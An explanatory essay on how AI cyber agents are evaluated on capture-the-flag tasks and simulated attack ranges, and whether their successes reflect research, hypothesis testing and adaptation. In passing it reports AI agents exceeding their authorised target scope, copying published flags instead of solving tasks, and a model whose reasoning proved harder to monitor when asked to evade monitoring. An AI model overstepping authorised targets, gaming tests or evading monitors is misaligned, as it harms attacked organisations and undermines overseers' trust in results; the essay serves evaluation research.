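# Do AI agents research, test hypotheses and adapt during long cyber tasks?

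## How cyber agents are tested and what would count as adaptation

A cyber agent is a language model with tools that let it work on a computer system. It issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command until it finishes or reaches a limit. Governments and AI companies test these agents on attack tasks to learn how much a model could help an attacker, or help a defender find weaknesses first. These tasks have grown long. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks on its own, work that would take human professionals days.

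Such a success alone does not show how the agent achieved it. The agent may have investigated an unfamiliar system, made guesses about it, checked them and changed its plan when a guess failed. But it may also have reproduced a published solution, followed hints, attacked a target that almost any approach would have broken, or succeeded once in many attempts. The difference matters for predicting how an agent will perform against a system unlike anything in its training, where one that investigates has some chance and one that depends on a remembered solution has much less.

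### The loop, the harness and the token budget

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a set of security tasks for agents, divide each step *t* of an agent's work into three parts:

$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$
$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$
$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

The model reads its memory *m* and writes a response *r*, which contains an action *a*. The surrounding software executes that action, which may change the state *s* of the system under attack, and returns an observation *o*. The response and the observation then go into memory for the next step.

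What an agent learns during a run can affect its later actions only through its memory, *m*. The Cybench agent's memory held the original instructions and the last three exchanges, so a clue from ten steps earlier was lost unless the model had kept copying it into later responses. Current agents can retain far more. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, Astra can keep notes during a long coding session and search earlier parts of it.

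The harness, which some sources call the "scaffold", is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the harness and model together. It is less clear how much the harness contributes. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a more flexible terminal and took the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from solving 17.5% of tasks to 20%, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%. With 40 tasks, that is a gain of one task and a loss of three, so neither change is strong evidence.

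*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) draws on more data, with over 25,000 runs on tasks from chemistry, physics and materials science. The choice between two harnesses accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. But the two harnesses differed only in how the model expressed its actions, so the result does not extend to a harness that adds hints or a better memory.

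Each run also has a token budget, which limits how much text the agent may read and write, measured in word fragments called tokens. Cybench's main runs allowed 15 steps, each with at most 6,000 input tokens and, for nearly all models, 2,000 output tokens, or about 120,000 tokens in total. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 50 million tokens on its harder puzzles and 100 million on simulated networks, where performance was still rising at the limit.

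### Puzzles, ranges and penetration tests

In a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, the agent must find a weakness in a small prepared system and use it to recover a hidden string, the flag. Scoring only requires checking whether the agent submitted the right string. Most early tests of cyber agents borrowed from security competitions, which regularly produce new CTF tasks in cryptography, web security, digital forensics and other fields.

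Cybench contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by the fastest human team's solve time, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Because many of the tasks were beyond the models of 2024, they also measured partial progress by breaking each task into subtasks, a series of questions with one correct answer each that leads up to the flag. Without subtasks, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovered 17.5% of the flags, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes. The subtask scores also showed a strength that the flag count alone would have missed. OpenAI's o1-preview recovered only 10% of the flags but scored 46.8% on the subtask questions, the highest of the eight models.

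In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model solved all 35 Cybench tasks it was given, in every attempt, and called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". OpenAI's table of cyber results for GPT-6 Astra does not include Cybench.

A CTF task usually tests one skill, while a cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which the agent has to link many steps to reach a goal. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges that AISI built: a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with 7. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) writes that the institute moved away from public CTF tasks because they lack realism, have limited complexity and poorly represent the monitoring a real defender would have in place.

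In a penetration test, a practice that predates AI, an organisation hires specialists to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses they find. No single flag marks the end, so the score is harder to define. *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a 2026 survey of automated penetration testing, argues that success or failure alone is no longer an adequate measure of these agents. It describes measures that range from plain success or failure to a progress rate between 0 and 1, and a framework with 11 fixed milestones. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) counts a success only after an audit of the trace, the stored record of what the agent did, saw and wrote.

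Milestones and subtasks measure how far an agent got but show little about how it chose its actions. To learn that, a grader has to read the trace.

### What to look for in a trace

Three terms need definitions that a reader can apply to a record of an agent's actions without determining what happens inside the model.

An agent does research when it learns a fact about the target that the task did not supply and a later action depends on that fact. An agent that scans everything but uses none of the results has not done research, even if its trace is long.

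A hypothesis test is an action that the agent chooses because the result would count for or against a guess stated beforehand. At least one possible result has to count against the guess.

Adaptation is a change of plan based on evidence the agent gathered during the run. A reader should be able to identify the original plan, the evidence, and the new plan.

An agent's score may not show whether it researched, tested hypotheses or adapted. Suppose two agents have to find a missing parcel. Both know that the courier recorded a delivery at two o'clock, that the doorstep is empty and that the signature on the form is unreadable. The checklist agent follows the same steps it uses for every missing parcel. It looks in the porch and the shed, asks next door, then tries the same house number in the next street, where it finds the parcel. The testing agent writes down two guesses, that the neighbour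 signed for the parcel or that somebody at the same number in the next street did. The neighbour has a red door and the other house has a green one, so the agent checks the courier's photograph of the delivery. The photograph shows a green door, so the agent drops the neighbour from its plan and goes straight to the next street, where it also finds the parcel.

Both agents have the parcel, so a grader who checks for the parcel gives each of them full marks. Counting steps would favour the testing agent, which took two steps while the checklist agent took four, but that depends on the order of the list. If the next street had been first, the checklist agent would have finished in one step. The checklist agent moved on after the neighbour said no, which is not adaptation in the sense above because the next item was already on the list and would have followed any failure.

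The clearest way to tell whether an agent is testing hypotheses or following a checklist is to change the evidence and see whether what it does changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on agents that answer questions from scientific data. The experimenters either removed the evidence behind the correct answer or reversed it so that the data favoured another option. When the evidence was removed, agents running on Claude models still earned 77% of the credit. They often noticed that it was missing but then answered from memory or by ruling out other options, partly because the format forced them to choose. When the evidence was reversed, many answers still did not change. The forced choice is a weaker explanation for this result, because the data supported a different option.

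Coding agents can pass a program's tests without working methodically. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs labelled "resolved", in which coding agents had repaired a program and passed its tests. It classed 10.7% of them as "Lucky", meaning that the run involved blind retries, repairs that broke something else, missing checks or work in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

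However, their method scores a run partly by its resemblance to other successful runs on the same task, which is a limitation for cyber tasks. An agent that had memorised the standard solution and executed it tidily would score very well, so a high score doesn't rule out pure recall. A low score is still good evidence that the agent was flailing.

Ríos-García and colleagues came closer to measuring adaptation as defined above. They labelled the steps of each trace as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, update or commitment, then linked them in a graph, where a cycle of guess, test and revision appears as a loop. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of traces, made a claim they never tested in 53%, and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26%. A language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 traces.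 The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the current frontier, and the tasks were scientific, so these rates should not be used as estimates for a 2026 cyber agent, though the labels carry over more easily.

An agent's record can contain many tests but no stated change in belief. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes one record in which a test followed every hypothesis and evidence followed 61% of the tests. The agent then moved on to more hypotheses or tests without ever stating a belief it had updated in response to the evidence.

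Any method that relies on what a model writes down can miss adaptation, because an agent may revise a guess without writing about it. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, and attributes this in part to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. The absence of a hypothesis test from the written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that no test took place. The sequence of actions provides stronger evidence, because it shows what the agent tried, what result it got, and whether its next action makes sense only in light of that result.

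### Other explanations of a success

Behavior that looks like research and adaptation could have four other explanations, and more than one can apply in a single run. A test that rules out one usually doesn't rule out the others.

Competitors often publish write-ups of CTF tasks, so an agent may solve a task by recalling a solution from training or finding one online during the run. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested both possibilities. Agents solved 14.4% of tasks in an old public collection but only 6.3% in five live competitions with previously unreleased tasks. This gap suggests recall but doesn't establish it, because the live tasks may have been harder. The evidence for lookup is more direct. When one agent was given web search, its score on the old tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Its logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of these the agent copied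 the flag.

To test whether agents are relying on recall, researchers use new tasks or altered versions of old ones. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar and Coppock (2026) rewrote the code of existing puzzles without changing the underlying solution. Across 13 configurations, agents coped well with new names and inserted code, but did worse when several changes were combined or the code was more deeply obscured. The results are evidence against word-for-word memory of a program, but the agents may still have remembered the general approach, which was deliberately kept the same.

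OpenAI's results for Astra show that scores on a fresh test can be hard to interpret. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software weaknesses, and 39% on a new version with 20 weaknesses from June to August 2026. Some of the drop may be because Astra remembered weaknesses in the older set. But some of the new weaknesses may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Astra also found and used two previously unknown weaknesses during the evaluation, which it cannot have remembered from a write-up.

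A score is evidence only if the agent solved the task as set. In OpenAI's September 2026 test of whether models exceed their assigned scope on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

Cybench's subtasks show how easily a task or harness can guide an agent. In one example, GPT-4o failed to identify the file that contained a flaw, but the next question named the file. The agent then answered every remaining question correctly and recovered the flag. The effect varied across the benchmark. With one attempt per task, subtasks raised GPT-4o from 12.5% to 17.5% of flags and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 17.5% to 15%. With a more flexible terminal and the best of three attempts, subtasks raised Sonnet from 20% to 27.5%, and the hardest task it solved went from one that took humans 11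 minutes to one that took them just over two hours.

The obvious test is to run the same task with and without the hints, and some newer evaluations also grade the kinds of evidence the agent gathers in each condition. Ríos-García and colleagues did something similar by giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On some procedural tasks, agents beat their normal success rate after receiving only one or two steps. On tasks that called for hypotheses, they improved only when given nearly the whole solution. A small hint can therefore help an agent a great deal when the remaining steps are routine, and a designer who supplies one may not realise how much it affected the result.

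When a target has many weaknesses, an agent that just tries one attack after another can look skilled. AISI says its own ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but leaves open how the model would perform against well-defended ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a 2026 RAND study, also calls for tests with active defenders.

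*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a test in which one agent defends a network while others attack it. On unchanging networks, attacking agents succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time. When an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 defended the network, it contained the attack completely in one scenario, losing none of 15 machines. In another, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines lost by 45%. Unlike stronger fixed defences, a defending agent changes the situation during the run, so a route that worked an hour ago may be closed. An attacker that still gets through has probably had to change its plan, but confirming this requires checking the trace.

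**Many tries.** Language models vary from run to run, and a headline figure may count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the chance that all of them succeed is $p^k$. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. At the other end, Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which succeeds three times running only about 42% of the time. First-attempt and all-attempt scores are the natural guard against this explanation.

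Counting an agent as successful if any of several runs succeeds is appropriate for some purposes, since an attacker may need only one success. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) argues that penetration-testing agents should be judged on the combined findings of several runs as well as on each run alone. The combined findings measure what repeated attempts would uncover, but they cannot show whether the agent learned during any single attempt.

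Repetition can also happen within a single run. With a large token budget, an agent can try one thing after another until something works, and counting runs would show only one successful run. Capping the number of actions would help, but it would also penalise patient investigation. A better check is whether the agent uses each failure to rule out possibilities and choose its next action, or whether it would have made the same moves in the same order if every result had been blank.

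## Two simulated attacks with a planned route: The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The steps require different skills, including web security, analysing compiled programs and using stolen credentials. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the steps are checkpoints that mostly have to be reached in order, and the later ones require longer series of actions and more specialist knowledge.

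Cooling Tower has only seven steps. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment, though parts of the range are ordinary IT. In both ranges the agent starts with a foothold inside the network and instructions to attack, so neither range tests whether it can break in from outside. Each run may use up to 100 million tokens.

Neither range has active defenders or a penalty for setting off alarms, so a wrong guess only wastes tokens. An attacker who faces defenders has a reason to think before acting, because they may lose their foothold after a clumsy guess.

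### Results from April to August 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI points out that it got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

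A month later, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results as further evidence that models can carry out long cyber tasks on their own.

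Ten runs is a small sample, so three completions in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine completions between them in twenty runs, the newer one would still lead by six to three or more about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because the newer checkpoint completed a range that the older one had failed to complete.

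In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable models in earlier tests had finished six and seven runs out of ten.

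The models are unlikely to have achieved these results through shortcuts, because AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The reports also include the failed runs, so the results don't come from selective counting. But a low completion rate would not hold back an attacker for long, because an attacker could afford to try repeatedly. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an older open-weight model. Ten attempts at either price would cost less than $1,000.

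### The argument from linked steps

AISI says each range "requires sustained planning and execution capability". An agent may have every skill an attack needs and still fail to complete it, because it forgets what it found earlier or pursues a lead that no longer serves the goal.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which proposes software to support agents on long tasks, starts from the same premise. It says the hard part is sustaining coherent progress, and describes agents that fail to keep an accurate record of what they have done and found and what remains to be done.

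AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 offers some support for this. The two models performed about equally well on 70 narrow cyber tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped progressing, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. If the models have similar skills, an obvious possible explanation for the gap is that Opus 4.6 is better at sustaining a long plan. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has so few ranges.

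There is a duller candidate, which is that Opus 4.6 makes slightly fewer mistakes.

### The arithmetic of 32 steps

Suppose that an agent gets through each step with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent of each other, and that one failure ends the run. The chance of finishing all 32 steps is then $p^{32}$, and the completion rates of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints give

$$p^{32} = 0.30 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.30^{1/32} \approx 0.963$$
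$$p^{32} = 0.60 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.60^{1/32} \approx 0.984$$

A rise of about two percentage points in reliability per step is enough to double the completion rate. That rise cuts the failure rate per step by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%. The newer checkpoint had only become less likely to slip at each step, but someone who saw only the final counts might conclude that it had learned to plan an attack.

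Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the general rule. Under the same assumptions, the longest task that a model completes with probability *s* has a length of about

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with a 96.3% chance of success at each step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 18 steps. Raising the per-step rate to 98.4% gives it the same chance on a task of about 43 steps. The closer *p* is to 1, the more each further gain in *p* adds to the length of task the agent has an even chance of finishing.

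The same model covers runs that stop partway. The average number of steps completed is the sum of the chances of getting through at least one step, at least two, and so on up to 32:

$$\text{average steps} = \sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k$$

GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 92.2% per step, and Opus 4.6's average of 16 to about 95.3%. A comparison on 70 narrow tasks could easily miss a difference of three percentage points. So the gap between the two models on The Last Ones could come from a small difference in ordinary reliability rather than a separate planning ability.

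Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates planning from execution. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then a series of words whose numbers the models had to look up and add to a running total. The experimenters supplied the plan, and the task required almost no knowledge. Even so, in one set of tests without written reasoning, the best performer, Qwen3-32B, went from near perfect accuracy on the first turn to below 50% within 15 turns. Models that reasoned before answering did far better, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps.

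This result weakens the argument from linked steps in both directions, because a model can fail a long task even when it has a perfect plan, and can complete thousands of linked steps without planning any of them. The comparison with The Last Ones is limited, since looking up a number and adding it is the same small job every time, while the steps of a simulated attack differ and the agent has to work out how to do each one. But the length of a chain doesn't by itself measure planning. The variety of its steps and how much the agent has to work out for itself could make The Last Ones a test of planning.

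### Unequal steps

Independence is assumed for convenience, and there is good evidence against it. In the same study, the models without written reasoning made more mistakes when their record already contained mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The reasoning models they tested did not show it.

A step can also be harder when it is part of a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments that asked two open reasoning models to complete either a certain number of steps or twice as many. The first half of the longer task was identical to the shorter task, but the models did worse on it in all four experiments. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

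Researchers have also disagreed about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure fitted agents' results on software and research tasks reasonably well. That would suggest that tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines during a task. Zhao argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether it does. If some tasks are harder than others, the agent fails the hard ones early and the easier ones remain, so the risk appears to decline even if it is constant within every task.

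That problem doesn't arise with the runs on The Last Ones, because they all attack the same network. We can therefore use each model's average number of steps to calculate the completion rate we would expect if every step were equally difficult, and compare it with the number of runs the model finished.

| Model | Average step reached | Completion rate implied by equal steps | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
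| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

If every step were equally hard, we would expect about nine completions in these 30 runs, but the models managed four. The samples are small, but all three models finished less often than their averages imply. Their runs tended to get well into the range but stop before the end. This could be because the later steps are harder, which fits TechInformed's description, or because the token budget runs out before the agent has finished.

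If the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had a 98.4% chance of getting through any step in any range, it would finish Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, about 89% of the time. It finished 30% of the time, which corresponds to only 84% per step. Steps in Cooling Tower are evidently much harder than steps in The Last Ones, so the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty. This also counts somewhat against the idea that linking many steps is the main difficulty, because the range with fewer steps was harder.

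### Retries and recovery

A failed action doesn't end a run, which is the biggest difference from the simple model. The agent can try again, and with 100 million tokens it can do so many times.

A rise from 3 completions to 6 could come from better skill, better planning or more persistence, and the counts alone don't show which. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a two-in-three chance of getting through a step on any one try. With three independent tries per step, it gets through 26 steps out of 27, or 96.3%, and finishes all 32 steps about 30% of the time. With a fourth try at each step, which could come from more persistence or a larger budget, it finishes about 67% of the time, even though it is no better at any single try and has no new strategy.

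Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, on a separate set of tests, Kimi K3 kept track of its attack's state, interpreted tool output correctly and recovered from failed approaches. This is closer to adaptation than to persistence alone. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages but solved none of the challenges in that set. These descriptions of the runs are Irregular's general judgments, which are weaker evidence than a count of how often a result changed the agent's plan, but they suggest that the difference between the two models is more than a slightly lower rate of mistakes.

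Other agents have recovered badly from mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that required research. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run and became visible after a median of another 67% of the run.

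A language model did the labelling, and a sample of failures cannot show how often agents recover in runs that succeed. But if a similar delay occurs in The Last Ones, an agent that stops at step 17 may have failed because of a wrong conclusion it drew at step 5, and a chart of steps completed would make step 17 look like the hard part.

AISI acknowledges a closely related problem with its charts, which show how many steps a model has completed as it uses tokens. When a model stalls, the charts alone cannot show whether it lacks the cyber skill for that step or cannot sustain a long plan. By the same reasoning, getting past a given step, such as step 11, doesn't show that the model's planning succeeded.

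### What a planted route leaves undecided

The Last Ones "contains an intentional attack path", which UK AISI and CAISI list as one of the ways the range differs from a real network. Its designers placed weaknesses in the machines so that each weakness leads towards the next.

Completing such a route is still good evidence of research. The steps mostly have to be done in order, and an agent that uses a credential from one machine to reach another must first have found it. Unless details of the range had leaked into its training data, a model could not have known in advance what each machine held. A memorised routine might tell an agent where to look, but the agent would still have to read what it found there.

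The evidence for hypothesis testing is much weaker. A range's designers can plant only weaknesses they already understand, and many of these will be of familiar types. An agent that knows these types well could check every machine for each one in turn. On an undefended network, it would eventually find the planted weakness this way without testing a hypothesis.

A planted route also removes the decision real attackers face about whether to continue. After ten hours without progress on a real network, an attacker doesn't know whether a way through exists, and it may be sensible to abandon a promising lead or the whole target. The Last Ones always has a way through, so persistence is always a good policy, and an agent that never gives up will look better than it would elsewhere. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent can recognise a dead end.

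The step count doesn't show how an agent chose its direction. A variant of the range could help if the designers removed one link in the route and opened another way round it without telling the agent. An agent that noticed the change and looked for a new route would have adapted, while one that kept attacking the missing link would have been following a familiar pattern. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route.

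## A hardened network with no planted route: Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It is AISI's hardest cyber range to date, and its designers did not plant a route to the goal. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports tests of three OpenAI models on this range. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every run they completed.

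### How AISI hardened the range

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises UK organisations on cyber security, reviewed the design. SpecterOps had also designed and built AISI's earlier ranges, according to a statement from AISI in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

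The designers used threat modelling: they listed what an attacker would want from the system and how they might try to get it, then chose defences to match. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls, which AISI describes as stronger than those in The Last Ones. AISI considers the new range significantly harder but cannot say precisely by how much, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

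A network with no planted route may still have a way through. Software has flaws that its makers don't know about, administrators get settings wrong, and two mistakes that look harmless can combine into an opening. Unlike The Last Ones, whose designers wrote a solution before the first run, Zero Energy had no planned solution, so any way through was one its designers had missed, or had noticed and thought too unlikely to matter.

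### Twelve runs out of twelve

| Model | Runs solved | 95% lower bound on success rate | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 76% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of twelve successes in a row is $p^{12}$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

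$$p^{12} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

A model with a true success rate below 78% would solve twelve runs in a row less than one time in twenty. The same calculation gives a threshold of 76% for GPT-6 Astra's eleven completed runs, or 66% if we count the interrupted run as a failure. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six runs out of ten. An agent with a 60% success rate would solve twelve in a row about 0.2% of the time, so luck is a very poor explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's result.

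The bound applies only to repeated attempts at this one network. Suppose Zero Energy were picked at random from all networks hardened to the same standard. Even if the model could certainly solve it, solving one network out of one tested would give a lower bound of just 5% on the share of such networks the model can solve. Only runs on other networks could raise that figure.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took about three times as long. Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months that AISI needed to build the range, but as Thesis9 points out, making a test is a different task from passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

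The two Astra models cost about the same per hour. Dividing median cost by median time gives about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra, and the fastest run cost about $9 an hour. The newer model therefore seems to be cheaper mainly because it finishes sooner. It may choose better leads or carry out much the same search more quickly.

### Why an unplanned route is stronger evidence

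On The Last Ones, an agent could manage by checking every machine for familiar weaknesses. In Zero Energy, people who know those weaknesses had already reviewed the design and tried to fix them, so an agent that checks for the same weaknesses should find far fewer.

The agents could not have remembered the route either, because the range was new. AISI kept internet access off throughout, so they could not look up a solution or download help. AISI says the models devised and carried out a new attack from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. Their general knowledge of network weaknesses still came from training. They could also have practised on similar networks, since SpecterOps sells dozens of ready-made ranges, but that would not have taught them the route through this one.

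Both ranges require research, but when no route is planned, the agent also has to judge which facts matter. No designer has arranged the clues, so most of the oddities it finds will lead nowhere. Testing guesses is an efficient way to tell which to pursue.

It isn't the only way, however. A design review checks the plan of a network, but the people who build the network can still make mistakes. They made at least one here, a misconfiguration that gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. If they made others, an agent might have found an ordinary, unplanted weakness by following an ordinary checklist. The range is also smaller than most company networks, so checking everything is more practical. Builders' mistakes can't explain everything GPT-6 Astra has found, though. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it also discovered unknown weaknesses in widely used real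 software.

GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and never succeeded, which counts against the idea that any persistent agent could have got in. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures don't show that the range was beyond it. A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that neither model had completed its hardest range, presumably Zero Energy, which AISI had called its hardest on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from October, and Claude Mythos 5 came out in June and is not Anthropic's most capable model.

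But ordinary differences in reliability could produce much of the gap between Astra and Sol, so the gap alone doesn't show that one investigates and the other doesn't. On a hypothetical route of 32 equally hard steps, an agent with a 99.2% chance of completing each step would finish about 77% of its runs, while one with a 91% chance would finish about 5%. To tell whether the models also worked differently, we need to know what they did during the runs.

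### Hypotheses, experiments and tools

AISI says both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". They treated the range as an open problem, formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

Models had already completed the 32-step attack in The Last Ones, and AISI had not seen original research of this kind in those runs, so completing a long attack evidently does not require it. Perhaps the lack of a planted route in Zero Energy led the Astra models to do research that earlier ranges had not required, or perhaps these models work this way on every target. AISI could help distinguish between these explanations by running the same models on The Last Ones and looking for the same behaviour.

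The tools are useful evidence because they are a record separate from the model's written reasoning. A program written to investigate one peculiarity of one network is hard to explain as a step on a list prepared in advance. But some tool-building may be much weaker evidence, because an agent without internet access may have to write its own copy of a standard tool, and a broken tool needs repair whatever the agent believes about the network. A grader would have to check why the agent needed each tool and how it used the output.

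AISI's description is more direct evidence of hypothesis testing than a completion count. It is weaker evidence of adaptation, because an agent can test a guess and then ignore the result. An agent that ignored refutations as often as the scientific agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied would probably have trouble solving Zero Energy in all twelve attempts, so some adaptation seems likely. A count of plans that changed after a failed test would be better evidence, since an agent could also succeed through persistence in a 15-hour run.

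The routes that different runs took could also help. AISI writes that the models identified "attack paths" it had not intentionally placed. The plural suggests more than one route, but it could be loose wording.

Comparing what the agents tried before they succeeded is a better way to judge whether they adapted than comparing the openings they used. An agent that dropped a promising lead after one decisive test, then chose a lead that the test had made more likely, would have adapted whichever route it ended up taking. If all 23 successful runs had gone through the same opening, that would suggest one weakness that a sufficiently capable agent reliably finds, and would be little evidence of flexibility. If the runs had used many different openings, the agents might have been flexible, but the network might also have had many weaknesses.

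### What the limits of the test weaken

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and from 10 to 13 November it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber work and extra vetting for people who want broader access. None of this weakens the evidence about how the models investigate. With safeguards on, a model might stop because it refused to continue, and a grader could mistake that for a failure to find the route.

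Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for alarms and respond. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with hardened defences, active monitoring and real-time incident response, and Zero Energy includes only part of that plan. AISI says its results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team a long time to notice it.

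The lack of a defending team also limits what the test can show about adaptation. The agents had to respond to what they discovered, but not to an opponent. A route that worked in the first hour presumably still worked in the tenth, and nobody locked an agent out after a clumsy attempt. This does not affect the finding that the agents discovered a route nobody had planted.

Zero Energy has no cloud systems and no real users, so an attacker has fewer possible ways in but also less to search. An agent that succeeds here could fail to find a way into a network many times larger, where checking everything is impractical, or it could find an easier one there.

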